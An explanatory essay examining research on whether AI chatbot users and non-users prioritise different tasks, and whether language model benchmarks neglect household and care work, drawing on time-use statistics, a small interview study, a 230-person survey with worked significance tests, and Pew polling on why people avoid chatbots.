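# Which tasks matter to AI users and non-users, and whether language model benchmarks cover household and care work

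## What is being compared, and what counts as a benchmark?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and write replies to what people type. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The well-known ones consist mostly of questions to answer, texts to write, code to produce or websites to operate. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) argued that these tasks suit people who already use chatbots, and that people who rarely or never use them put more weight on physical chores and on caring for others. Testing that argument requires defining "housework" and "care" carefully, because each covers quite different activities.

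### One fall and the work that follows

Suppose a woman's 79-year-old father, who lives alone across town, falls in his kitchen and breaks a hip. The hospital will send him home in six days. Before then she has to get a bed downstairs, take up the loose rugs, fill his fridge and do his laundry. These tasks are all physical work on objects. Once he is home, someone must help him out of bed, wash him and steady him on the way to the toilet. This hands-on care is also physical, but it is done to a person who feels pain and embarrassment. She also has paperwork to do: an insurance claim, an application for a home aide and a letter asking her employer for leave. And all week she has to keep track of which brother can come on Thursday, whether the new painkiller is safe to take with the old pills, and who will notice if her father stops eating. Sociologists call this work of planning, remembering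 and coordinating "the mental load."

A chatbot could do a fair amount of this work. It could draft the letter to the employer, explain a clause in the insurance policy and turn the discharge notes into a calendar, and a version that can operate a web browser might also book the physiotherapist. It cannot carry the bed or hold her father up. But some physical tasks also require knowledge that a chatbot can provide, such as where to put one's feet when moving a man with a mended hip from bed to chair. And some of the mental load requires somebody in the room, since only a person who sees the untouched plate knows that he isn't eating. So we can't tell how much a language model could do for survey respondents just because they tick "physical tasks".

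Household work is unpaid work that keeps a home running, such as cooking, cleaning, repairs, shopping and paperwork. Care work is looking after children or ill, disabled or older people. Paid aides also do care work, but the argument about users and non-users is mostly about unpaid care. Both household and care work involve a mental load, which is the work of planning and keeping track of what needs to be done.

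The daughter's situation is common. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2025), 38.2 million people, or 14% of the population aged 15 and over, gave unpaid care in 2023–24 to someone aged 65 or older with a condition related to ageing. Of these carers, 47% cared for a parent, and 79% cared only for people they did not live with.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

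*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, describes a benchmark as a series of steps. Researchers choose a phenomenon, such as reasoning, and design a task to measure it. They score the task with a metric, then use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. The scoring method varies considerably with the task.

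Question answering is the easy case. If a benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, a program compares the model's answers with an answer key, and a model that gets 150 right scores 75%. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, works this way. NIST, the US standards agency, used it as one of three common benchmarks in a statistical study of 22 models.

Writing tasks have no answer key, so graders need a rubric, a list of criteria each worth points. For an email telling a school that a child will be absent, they might give two points for the child's name and the date, one for the reason, one for asking about missed homework and one for a suitable tone. A person or another language model reads the email and awards the points, and an email that earns four out of five scores 80%. The same email could get a different score under a different rubric.

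To test website navigation, testers might build a copy of a clinic's booking site and instruct the model to book the earliest free appointment on a Tuesday. The model reads the pages, clicks and types. When it stops, a program checks the site's database, and the model passes if there is a single booking with the right name and hour. If it passes 30 such tasks out of 50, it scores 60%. More can go wrong in this kind of test than in one scored with an answer key. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that works on AI evaluation, lists additional difficulties in testing agents (models that use tools and work through many steps), including how reliable the agent is, what software surrounds the model and how the testers set up the closed environment it works in.

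Developers usually run many benchmarks together as an evaluation suite, so the mix of tasks matters as well as the scores. A suite might have 900 tasks about code and 100 about care. A model that gets 90% on code and 40% on care would score 85% overall. Raising the care result to 60% would be a large improvement for anyone in the daughter's position, but the overall score would rise only to 87%, so a developer who watches that score has little reason to work on care.

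A high total also doesn't establish that a model is useful at home. *Measuring what Matters* uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. A score from coding tasks is poor evidence about care. NIST's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommended benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledged that they cannot serve every evaluation purpose.

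### Three lists of what people do

To find out which tasks the benchmarks miss, researchers need a list of tasks to compare them with. Three such lists recur in this research, and officials created each for some other purpose.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults aged 16 to 65 in reading, numeracy and problem solving. Interviewers also ask how often people do certain tasks. *The background questionnaire of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* explains that they ask about reading, writing, calculation and the use of digital devices both at work and in everyday life, but about physical labour, precise work with the hands and cooperation with others only at work. The survey therefore covers the daughter's form-filling but not her lifting, and it has no category for care. The answers give only frequency, and the OECD cautions that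 the questions do not cover how difficult or important the tasks are.

Zhou and colleagues based the ten tasks in their questionnaire on an earlier round of this survey. They applied the physical category to the home, with cleaning, cooking and yard work as examples, and added "caring for others" because the people they interviewed kept raising it. Their argument relies on these two categories, but the OECD's list limits physical tasks to the workplace and has no category for caring for others.

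O*NET is the US government's database of paid occupations and the tasks each involves. By August 2026 it held data from workers or occupational experts for 912 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Its task ratings cover relevance, frequency and importance to the job. Under the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*, an occupation counts only if people do the work "for pay or profit", and O*NET's *Coding Assistance* confirms that this rule applies to O*NET too. The rule includes unpaid relatives in a family business but excludes occupations that only volunteers have. The database therefore contains many cooking, cleaning and nursing tasks, because people do them for a living. It covers a home health aide who washes someone's father, but not the daughter who does the same on the aide's day off, and no occupation consists of persuading relatives to help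 with care.

The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) covers a whole day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Interviewers telephone one person aged 15 or over in each sampled household and ask what they did the day before. The 2025 results, published in June in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), are based on interviews with about 6,100 people. This is the only one of the three lists that properly includes unpaid household and care work, but it misses some of that work because interviewers record only the main activity at any moment, except for the care of children under 13. If the daughter spends her drive to the office working out who will sit with her father, interviewers record only the commute, which is counted as work.

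The sorting rules also produce some odd results. Making breakfast for one's son counts as a household activity, not childcare, but filling in an insurance application for one's spouse counts as help for a household member. If a daughter cooks soup for her father while he lives across town, that is help for someone outside the household. If he moves in with her, cooking the same soup becomes a household activity. Because care is spread across categories like this, interviewers ask about eldercare separately. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics found that on days when people gave eldercare, 39% of them did some of it during leisure, for instance while keeping the person company. The ordinary care categories therefore undercount care.

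Researchers now use two of these lists to sort what people ask chatbots. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) matched work-related conversations to O*NET tasks and all others to ATUS activities.

### How many hours household work and care take

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives these averages for 2025, in hours per day. They include weekends and cover everyone aged 15 and over, whether or not the person did the activity that day.

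| Main activity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Household activities | 2.38 | 1.58 |
| Buying goods and services | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Caring for and helping household members | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Caring for and helping people outside the household | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Paid work and related activities | 2.84 | 3.82 |

The four unpaid rows add up to 3.92 hours for women, 2.69 for men and 3.32 for both sexes together, the same as the average for paid work. These totals slightly overstate unpaid work, since buying services includes getting a haircut and waiting at the doctor's. Without the buying row, the totals are 3.15 hours for women and 2.08 for men. Either way, an evaluation suite built around paid occupations omits an amount of activity not far short of all the paid work in the country.

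The averages also hide how unevenly care is distributed. In homes with a child under six, women spent 2.8 hours a day on childcare as their main activity and men 1.7, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. The category closest to the mental load is household and personal organisation and planning, at 0.18 hours for women and 0.09 for men, or about eleven minutes and five. These figures count planning only when it was a person's main activity, so they are better read as a minimum than as an estimate. All the 2025 figures also call for caution, because the federal shutdown left no diaries for 30 September to 11 November and the statisticians gave extra weight to the later weeks of the year to fill the gap.

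### Two claims, and four things a survey can measure

Zhou and colleagues claim that users and non-users prioritize different tasks, and that benchmarks reflect users' priorities. They count people who open a chatbot every few months as non-users, though other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, even if both groups had the same priorities, benchmarks might still neglect housework and so serve both groups equally badly.

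"Follow" can also mean either that benchmarks resemble what users care about or that they do so because developers study users. The scoring examples suggest a rival explanation, that code and multiple-choice questions are easier to mark than a conversation about a frail parent. Zhou and colleagues grant that automated metrics are easier to design for structured tasks. If ease of marking is the main cause, interviewing more non-users will not change the benchmarks much until somebody finds a good way to grade less structured tasks.

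Evidence about priorities is hard to interpret because a task's importance, its unpleasantness, the wish for AI help with it and the actual use of AI for it are four separate things. An evening with her father may be the most important part of the daughter's week, but she doesn't find it unpleasant and doesn't want AI to do it for her. She finds the insurance claim tedious and would gladly give it to a chatbot. Yet she may never have done so, perhaps because it hasn't occurred to her or because she doesn't trust a chatbot with her father's medical details. She may instead use one for minor questions, such as how long to boil lentils.

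In Zhou and colleagues' questionnaire, respondents picked the three tasks most important in their work or personal life and, in a separate question, the three that had caused the most "pain points". They then rated how much more assistance they needed with each task, from anyone, and how likely they would be to use an AI tool that was good at it. These questions measure different things, so an answer to one can't be treated as an answer to another.

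Time spent on an activity measures none of the four. Americans watch television for 2.6 hours a day, longer than they spend on all household activities together, but that is not a reason to build a television benchmark. Usage logs, the records of what people ask a chatbot, measure only actual use. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out people who have not yet taken up AI, and sorting more conversations would not fill that gap.

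## Do users and non-users name different tasks as most important?

The direct evidence that users and non-users name different tasks as most important comes from two small studies by Zhou and colleagues. They interviewed 23 people with little or no experience of chatbots in spring 2024 and surveyed 230 people in spring 2025. In the survey, people who rarely or never used chatbots were far more likely than regular users to name physical tasks among their top priorities, and somewhat more likely to name caring for others. The groups did not clearly differ on five of the ten tasks. The difference on physical tasks is too large to be due to chance in sampling, though its cause is unclear, and the evidence for a difference on care is much weaker.

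Zhou and colleagues published the work as a position paper in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on language processing. They argue for a change in how researchers work and use the two studies to illustrate the argument.

### What 23 interviewees found tedious or hard

In pilot sessions with 15 people, Zhou and colleagues learned that people who don't use chatbots struggle to imagine what they would do with one. Showing them the usual examples, such as trivia questions and code, would have suggested that those were the correct uses. So the interviewers first asked which tasks in their ordinary lives were tedious or challenging, and on which topics they had trouble finding good information. They then showed recordings of ChatGPT in use. The interviews took place over Zoom, lasted up to an hour and covered both paid work and home life.

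None of these questions asked what was important, so the interviews are evidence only about what people find unpleasant or difficult. A follow-up question about supporting other people, which gave teaching, advising and caring as examples, also prompted some of the comments about care.

The researchers found their interviewees by snowball sampling, in which early contacts lead to later ones, starting with people from their own communities in states such as Delaware and Oklahoma. They meant to exclude anyone who had used a chatbot more than ten times, although one of the 23 interviewees reported having done so. Fourteen had never used a chatbot, and 19 were women. The team had contacted 40 women and 15 men, but far fewer of the men qualified, because they had already tried chatbots. Seven interviewees worked in health care, the most common field, which may have made care come up more often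 than it would in another group.

The researchers labelled the transcripts passage by passage, compared labels in small groups and then sorted them together. This produced 21 needs, which they grouped under broader headings.

| Need | What it covers | Interviewees who voiced it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid labour | Organising, coordinating, planning | 10 (43%) |
| Domestic work | Domestic duties, including the mental load | 9 (39%) |
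| Continuous learning | Keeping up with new technology | 9 (39%) |
| Software interaction | Working with existing software | 7 (30%) |
| Emotional support | Supporting other people | 7 (30%) |
| Cross-cultural communication | Talking across cultures and generations | 7 (30%) |
| Non-trivial information | Questions that a search alone can't answer | 5 (22%) |
| Accommodations | Finding and learning about physical accommodations | 5 (22%) |
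| Physical chores | Routine chores | 5 (22%) |

Sixteen people (70%) also mentioned things that gave them no trouble, mainly calculation and creative work.

Zhou and colleagues write that over half of the interviewees mentioned domestic labour. The count supports this if one combines the first two rows of the table, which gives 13 of 23. But only five people mentioned physical chores. Most of the others were burdened by the mental load. One mother described her main job as negotiating to "make sure everybody's happy". Another interviewee called scheduling "a huge nightmare", but was talking about coordinating the timetables of students in two school grades, which sounds like a paid job. The researchers quote this as an example of the mental load at home, yet their own tally lists that person under neither unpaid labour nor domestic work.

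The larger limitation is that the interviews included no regular users. People who use ChatGPT all day at work may complain just as much about school pick-ups, so the finding that 43% expressed a need for help with organising doesn't show that non-adopters feel this need more than users do.

Zhou and colleagues defend their small sample on the grounds that qualitative work of this kind is not meant to yield universal claims about non-adopters. They wanted to "build intuition and map the landscape", and they cite four comparable interview studies with between 12 and 24 participants. I think most researchers would accept this defence for finding needs that nobody had thought to test, because a need that five people describe in detail exists whether or not it is common. But the defence doesn't justify using the interviews to compare groups, so those comparisons depend entirely on the survey.

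### Ten tasks and three picks

Zhou and colleagues recruited survey participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used its option for matching a sample to the US census on gender, age and ethnicity, and randomly turned away some regular chatbot users to make the groups closer in size. The final sample had 136 non-adopters and 94 adopters, and only 18 of the 230 were 65 or older. All of them were comfortable enough online to fill in questionnaires for money, which many people who avoid chatbots may not be.

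Respondents picked their three most important tasks from a list of ten, each shown with examples. The researchers included creative tasks because such tasks are common in research on language models.

| Task | Examples shown to respondents | Who picked it more often |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | Cleaning, cooking, yard work | Non-adopters |
| Caring for others | Emotional support; caring for children, a sick person or a pet | Non-adopters |
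| Writing and reading | Emails, documents | Adopters |
| Technology navigation | Uploading tax documents, scheduling appointments online | Adopters |
| Creative tasks | Designing, brainstorming, crafting | Adopters |
| Obtaining and understanding information | Health, politics | No clear difference |
| Calculation | Budgeting, converting measurements | No clear difference |
| Communication | Giving instructions, explaining something | No clear difference |
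| Learning new skills | Recipes, languages, hobbies | No clear difference |
| Collaborating with others | Planning a family trip, sharing expenses | No clear difference |

Non-adopters were over four times as likely as adopters to name physical labour as most important (z = 6.13) and 60% more likely to name caring for others (z = 2.35).

Users and non-users did not clearly differ on "Collaborating with others", the last row of the table. Of the ten options, it is the closest to the mental load, the household burden that interviewees raised most. The mental load is also the household work that a chatbot could most plausibly help with, since it consists of schedules, messages and lists. The big gap between the groups was on cleaning, cooking and yard work, which a language model can give advice about but can't do.

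The groups gave much more similar answers to the separate question about "pain points". Zhou and colleagues highlight only one difference, which is that adopters more often named learning new skills. Many of the other tasks showed no significant difference. A developer trying to relieve people of their worst chores would therefore have less reason to treat the two groups separately than one trying to serve their priorities.

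### The z-test worked by hand

If adopters and non-adopters had identical priorities, two samples of them would still differ a little by luck. Statisticians use a two-proportion z-test to judge whether a gap is bigger than luck would usually produce. They divide the gap between the two shares by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to create:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

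Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that picked the task, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the share in both groups combined.

Physical labour can serve as an example, using made-up counts that come close to the published result. In these counts, 67 of the 136 non-adopters (49%) and 10 of the 94 adopters (11%) picked it, a gap of 0.386. Across both groups, 77 of 230 people picked it, so p is 0.335. The standard error is the square root of 0.335 × 0.665 × (1/136 + 1/94), or 0.0633. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a z of 6.1. If the two groups had the same priorities, a z at least this far from zero in either direction would turn up about once in a billion surveys.

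These counts are illustrative, but the real ones can't be very different. If "over four times" means between four and five times, a z of 6.13 with groups of this size implies that about 48% to 53% of non-adopters picked physical labour, compared with 10% to 13% of adopters.

By the same reasoning, the ratio of 1.6 and z of 2.35 for caring imply that about 40% of non-adopters and 25% of adopters picked it, or roughly 55 of 136 people and 24 of 94. The gap is then 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 27 points. If four of those 55 non-adopters had chosen another task, z would fall to 1.9, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

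### Ten chances to find a difference

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, is below 5%. Testing more tasks makes it more likely that at least one difference will be a false positive. With ten independent tests and two identical groups, that probability would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests here are not independent, because each person made exactly three picks, but running ten of them still increases the risk. Zhou and colleagues report no correction for it.

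The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tasks, a result must have a p-value below 0.005, which requires a z-score of about 2.8. The result for physical labour easily meets this threshold, but the result for caring for others does not, because its p-value is about 0.019.

Some statisticians would object to using Bonferroni's rule here because it is strict. It limits the chance of even one false alarm among the ten comparisons, but it can miss real differences. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and loosens the threshold at each step, with 0.005 for the smallest, 0.010 for the next, and so on. Caring would pass if at least three other tasks had smaller p-values.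 Physical labour certainly did, and the three tasks that adopters favoured may have too.

Whether the care result is significant depends on which correction is used, which makes it a poor basis for a claim about what most Americans want. I would treat it as a lead worth following up. The interviews offer some support, since interviewees raised care and emotional support both with and without prompting. But their answers led the researchers to put caring on the list, so they can't serve as an independent check on the result.

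### What the labels cover

Of the 136 non-adopters, 98 used a chatbot every few months and only 38 had never used one, so "people who seldom use chatbots" would be a more accurate name for the group. The 38 who had never used one are too few to study separately. If half of them picked physical labour, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way.

It is less clear who the adopters were. Zhou and colleagues define them in the main text as people who use chatbots a few times a week or every day, but in the appendix as daily users only. Both definitions leave out people who use a chatbot a few times a month, although the questionnaire offered that answer, and these people aren't counted as non-adopters either. Excluding them makes a gap between the groups easier to detect, but also makes it larger than the gap between typical light and moderate users. If the adopters were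 all daily users, the study compares people at the two extremes of chatbot use.

The task labels also make the answers harder to compare. "Caring for others" included emotional support and pet care as well as care for children and sick people, so someone looking after a dog could choose the same option as someone looking after an injured parent. It also overlaps with physical labour, because cooking dinner for a toddler fits both options. If adopters tended to count that as care and non-adopters as physical labour, their answers would differ even if they did the same tasks.

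The limit of three picks is useful because many people would otherwise rate everything as important, but it also makes the results depend on one another. In each group, the shares for the ten tasks must add up to 300%. If non-adopters were 39 points ahead on physical labour and 15 points ahead on caring, they had to be 54 points behind on the other eight tasks combined. The adopters' preference for writing, technology and creative work therefore partly follows from those two gaps and is not a separate finding.

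The three-pick limit can create a difference between people whose home lives are identical. Suppose the daughter has an office job. She might pick caring for others, writing and technology, leaving no pick for the cooking and laundry she does every evening. A year after retiring, she might pick caring, physical labour and learning new skills. She does no more housework than before and it matters no more to her, but leaving her job has freed a pick for it. Separate ratings of each task, say from 0 to 10, would have shown whether adopters think housework is less important or just have more tasks competing for their three picks.

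Zhou and colleagues also asked how often people had encountered each task in the past three months, but they don't report the results. Those results might have shown whether non-adopters do more physical work or just rank it higher.

### Gender, schooling and jobs

Adopters and non-adopters also differed in gender, location, education and income, any of which could affect which tasks they find important. In the survey, women were 30% less likely than men to be adopters, and people in rural areas were 40% less likely than people in cities. People without a two-year degree were nearly three times less likely to be adopters than people with a professional degree. Non-adopters also tended to earn less than $70,000 a year. American women spend about 50% more time than men on household activities, for example, so a group with more women may well pick housework more often for that reason alone.

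The standard remedy is to compare users and non-users who are otherwise similar, either by looking at women and men separately or by fitting a statistical model that includes gender, education and other characteristics alongside chatbot use. Zhou and colleagues compare the raw shares and report neither of these analyses.

Gender could explain less than half of the gap between non-adopters and adopters on physical labour. The published counts imply that women made up a little under 60% of the non-adopters and a little over 40% of the adopters. If every woman picked physical labour, no man did, and chatbot use made no difference, the gap would be at most about 18 points. The actual gap was around 39. If women and men differed by a more believable 20 points, gender would account for only three or four points of the gap on physical labour, and the same amount of the 15-point gap on caring.

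Education could explain more of the physical result than gender. By a similar estimate, about 45% of the non-adopters lacked a two-year degree, against 16% of the adopters, which could produce a gap of at most 29 points. Neither gender nor education could produce the whole physical result alone, but several such differences together might, especially if they accompany a difference in jobs.

Jobs seem to me the most serious rival explanation. The question was about importance in "your work or personal life", and the option read "physical labor", so a hotel cleaner, a line cook or a gardener could have picked it because it is their job. AI use at work also varies widely by job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers and linked their use of generative AI to detailed occupations and tasks. Existing scores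 of how exposed each job is to AI explained some of the variation in use, but far from all of it. If people in manual jobs are less likely to use chatbots and also name physical labour because of those jobs, answers to the importance question would show a large gap between users and non-users even if both groups felt the same about housework.

Zhou and colleagues asked respondents for their field of work, so they could check this by rerunning the comparison without anyone in a manual trade. Checking the role of family would be harder, because they asked how many people lived in the household but not whether any of them were children or needed care.

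The makeup of a group of non-users also depends on what they are not using. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) compared people in several countries who do and don't turn to language models for emotional support. In the United States, non-users were more likely to be women, to be married and to be aged 35 to 44, but less likely to have a low socioeconomic status. Zhou and colleagues' non-adopters, by contrast, had less schooling and lower incomes. Married people around 40 are probably more likely to have children at home, so a survey that defined non-users by emotional support might find that users and non-users differ on care tasks for that reason.

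If the people missing from usage logs care more about housework, benchmarks built on those logs will underrepresent it, whether the reason is schooling, gender or dislike of chatbots. But the remedy depends on the reason. If the difference is due to gender or education, a developer could correct for it by giving more weight to the women and less educated people among current users, without recruiting non-users. If it is due to manual jobs, the underrepresented tasks are paid ones, which O*NET already lists in detail, and the finding is little evidence about unpaid work at home.

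### Larger surveys

A sample of 230 is small for a question about the whole country. For a share near one half, the margin of error is about 8 points among the 136 non-adopters and 10 among the 94 adopters. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, but it asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't, not which tasks are important to them.

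AARP, the US organisation for people aged 50 and over, reports in *Navigating the World of AI* that 71% of that age group are interested in AI for monitoring safety at home and in public, and 38% in AI for emotional support. However, these percentages combine users and non-users, and they measure interest in AI help rather than how important people consider the tasks.

*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the largest recent survey on household and care tasks. The researchers asked Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant that could give advice and carry out tasks on a computer but do no physical work. Each respondent saw up to 30 everyday activities, drawn from time-use surveys, and stated the most they would have paid for help with each over all of 2025. The researchers recruited people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and income.

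Household activities and services had the highest estimated value, at $505 billion a year nationally. Caring for and helping others came second, at $329 billion. Together they made up 48% of the roughly $1.7 trillion total. The household category includes managing money and arranging repairs, so much of its value comes from paperwork and planning rather than cleaning. Each category's total is the sum of the answers for every activity within it, so the totals also depend on how finely the researchers divided the categories.

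The study by Yang and colleagues does not replicate the earlier survey, because it reports no comparison between people who use AI and people who don't, and it measures willingness to pay for digital help rather than importance. The researchers also excluded 2,011 of 3,837 respondents for failing at least one of five screening questions, most of which tested whether they understood what the assistant could do. People who had never used a chatbot may have been more likely to fail, so users may be overrepresented among the remaining 1,826.

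Even so, the results make it less likely that only people who avoid chatbots care about home and family. If that were true, a broad sample of adults, perhaps tilted towards users, would probably not have assigned almost half of the total value to those areas. It is more plausible that regular users care about them too but, with only three picks in the earlier survey, chose tasks from their jobs over housework. If Yang and colleagues asked respondents how often they use AI, they could test this fairly easily.

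If the true shares for caring are 40% and 25%, a replication would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the Bonferroni-corrected threshold. It would also need to separate people who have never used a chatbot from occasional users, ask about paid and unpaid work in separate questions, and record who has someone to look after.

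## Do non-users want AI help with these tasks?

Most Americans who don't use chatbots say they aren't interested in them and don't expect to start soon. This is good evidence about demand for chatbots, but much weaker evidence about demand for help with housework and care, because the pollsters asked about the technology rather than specific tasks. A woman can have no interest in ChatGPT and still want someone else to handle her father's insurance claim. The studies that focus on tasks are small and rarely distinguish non-users from users. Their participants mostly ask for reminders, information and help with planning, and the carers among them want people to stay involved.

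### Who the non-users are

*Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on Pew's February survey, reports that 49% of US adults ever use a chatbot and 51% don't (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Ever use a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 47% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| White | 46% |
| Black | 49% |
| Hispanic | 49% |
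| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |

Age makes the biggest difference to whether people use chatbots. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use one, so the 79-year-old with the broken hip probably doesn't. His daughter probably doesn't either if she is in her fifties.

More older people are using chatbots, though. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% in early 2025 to 44% a year later, and from 10% to 19% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they ever use it. People who had tried it and given up could answer yes only to the old question, so the real rise may be slightly larger.

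The gap between men and women in chatbot use depends on how often someone must use a chatbot to count as a user. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues now consider that gap closed. But 27% of men use one every day, compared with 20% of women, which makes women about a quarter less likely to be daily users. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference, 30%, in their own survey, which counted only frequent users as adopters.

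Pew also defines non-users differently. Most non-adopters in the Zhou survey were occasional users, whom Pew would generally count as users. Pew's findings on why people don't use AI therefore apply to only a minority of the survey's non-adopters. They apply better to the interviewees, most of whom had never used a chatbot.

Gottfried and colleagues break chatbot use down by income but not by education. In an earlier Pew survey of workers, reported by the technology news site Futurism, just over half of those who used AI had a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of those who didn't. But that survey leaves out retired people, who must make up a large part of the non-users.

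### Why they stay away

Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) asked non-users how much each of five possible reasons applied to them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
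| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Lack of interest is the most common reason non-users give, but it could mean that a person has tried chatbots or read about them and found nothing useful, objects to AI on principle, or has little idea what a chatbot does. The last is fairly common. Gottfried and colleagues report that 13% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots, and Pew asked every non-user about its list of reasons, including those who had heard nothing. If hardly any of that 13% use chatbots, they make up about a quarter of the people who gave reasons.

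The non-users who lack interest in chatbots also overlap with those who don't know how to use them. Counting major and minor reasons together, 83% of non-users cited lack of interest and 55% cited not knowing how. Those shares add up to 138%, so at least 38% of non-users gave both reasons.

Worries about privacy matter especially for care, because help with a parent's medicines or a benefits claim requires details that many people would rather not share. A developer could address distrust of accuracy, at least partly, by testing a model on care questions and publishing the error rate, but a higher score would not reassure someone who objects to the company having her father's medical notes.

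Most non-users (67%) said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 40% said "not at all likely". Only 5% said they were highly likely to, while 16% said somewhat likely and 12% weren't sure. Non-users may be underestimating how likely they are to start. When ChatGPT use rose from 34% to 44% within a year, about 15% of the people who hadn't been using it started, after subtracting those who stopped. To match that rate, everyone in the "highly likely" group and more than half of the "somewhat likely" group would have to start using chatbots.

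Some people who never use chatbots still read text from a language model. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and 51% never use a chatbot, so the two groups must overlap by at least 11% of adults, or about a fifth of non-users.

Robot vacuum cleaners are a better comparison for physical chores. Gottfried and colleagues found that 12% of people aged 65 and over own one with AI features, compared with 9% of adults under 30. Yet people under 30 are nearly three times as likely to use a chatbot. Young adults may have smaller homes and less money, and the figures don't show whether the older owners use chatbots. Still, people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots least, don't seem unusually reluctant to use a robot vacuum.

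### The interviewees who wanted to learn

Zhou and colleagues describe a different kind of non-user. They write that many of their interviewees had run into obstacles but were not opposed to chatbots. One said she was bad at technology and "no one wanted to help me". Another had heard of ChatGPT from a younger sister, who promised to teach her but never did. Some had trouble typing or reading on a screen, and people who spoke English as a second language struggled with long replies. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many non-adopters may become users if the tools are easier to use, though they don't count how many of the 23 wanted to learn.

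These interviews are compatible with Pew's results, partly because people who wanted nothing to do with AI had little reason to agree to an interview. The recruitment email announced a project on "Broadening Applications of Public Chat Models" and promised a tutorial on ChatGPT. The consent form listed learning how to fit chatbots into daily life as a likely benefit, and participants received a $30 gift card. Pew recruits its panel by post from a random sample of addresses, surveys it on many subjects and interviews some members by telephone, so it is more likely to reach people who avoid AI.

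The interviews may also have raised interest. Interviewers picked the recorded demonstrations that best suited the tasks a person had just complained about, such as writing a note to a school or a grocery list for a vegan family. Most people would find such a demonstration more appealing than the word "chatbot" in a questionnaire, and it is awkward to tell a friendly researcher that her demonstration didn't interest you. But people who have seen a tool do something relevant can better judge whether they want it. Because of the demonstrations, the interviews are a poor measure of how many non-users are interested today, though they show fairly well how some of them react once they know what the tools can do.

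The group of non-users also changed in the nearly two years between the interviews and Pew's survey. In August 2024, a few months after the interviews, 28% of US adults had heard nothing about chatbots and another 38% had heard of them but never used one, so about 42% of non-users had heard nothing. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 25%. Curious people have been leaving the group as they start using chatbots. If the woman with the younger sister has since had her lesson, Pew would now count her as a user. The remaining non-users are likely to be less interested, on average, than those of 2024, even if no individual has changed her mind.

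Pew can therefore estimate how common each reason is among non-users to within about 2 percentage points, based on its sample of 2,502. The interviews can show that some non-users are willing to use AI and what is stopping them. Neither study measured how many non-users would accept AI help with a particular household or care task.

### Non-use by choice and by circumstance

In 2002, Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, and two colleagues classified people who did not use the internet by whether their non-use was voluntary and whether they had ever been online. This gives four groups. Resisters have never used the technology because they don't want to, and rejecters used it but stopped by choice. The excluded have never had the means or the skill to use it, and the expelled once had access but lost it. Applied to AI, a retired nurse who stops using ChatGPT after it gets a dose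 wrong is a rejecter, and a widower who could use it only with his son's help is expelled when the son moves away.

Pew asks whether people ever use a chatbot, which doesn't distinguish the four groups because all of them would answer no. The reasons Pew lists separate the groups only roughly. Not knowing how to use a chatbot suggests involuntary non-use, but distrust could come from a bad experience or from the news.

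Zhou and colleagues use the distinction between voluntary and involuntary non-use to argue that researchers should make non-use "a *choice*, rather than an inevitable circumstance". Evaluators therefore need different tests for different non-users. For people who are excluded, how a task is put to the model may matter more than its subject. A benchmark of fluent, neatly typed questions doesn't test whether a model can handle a rambling spoken request or keep its answer short. For people who gave up after an error, the useful test is the kind of task that went wrong.

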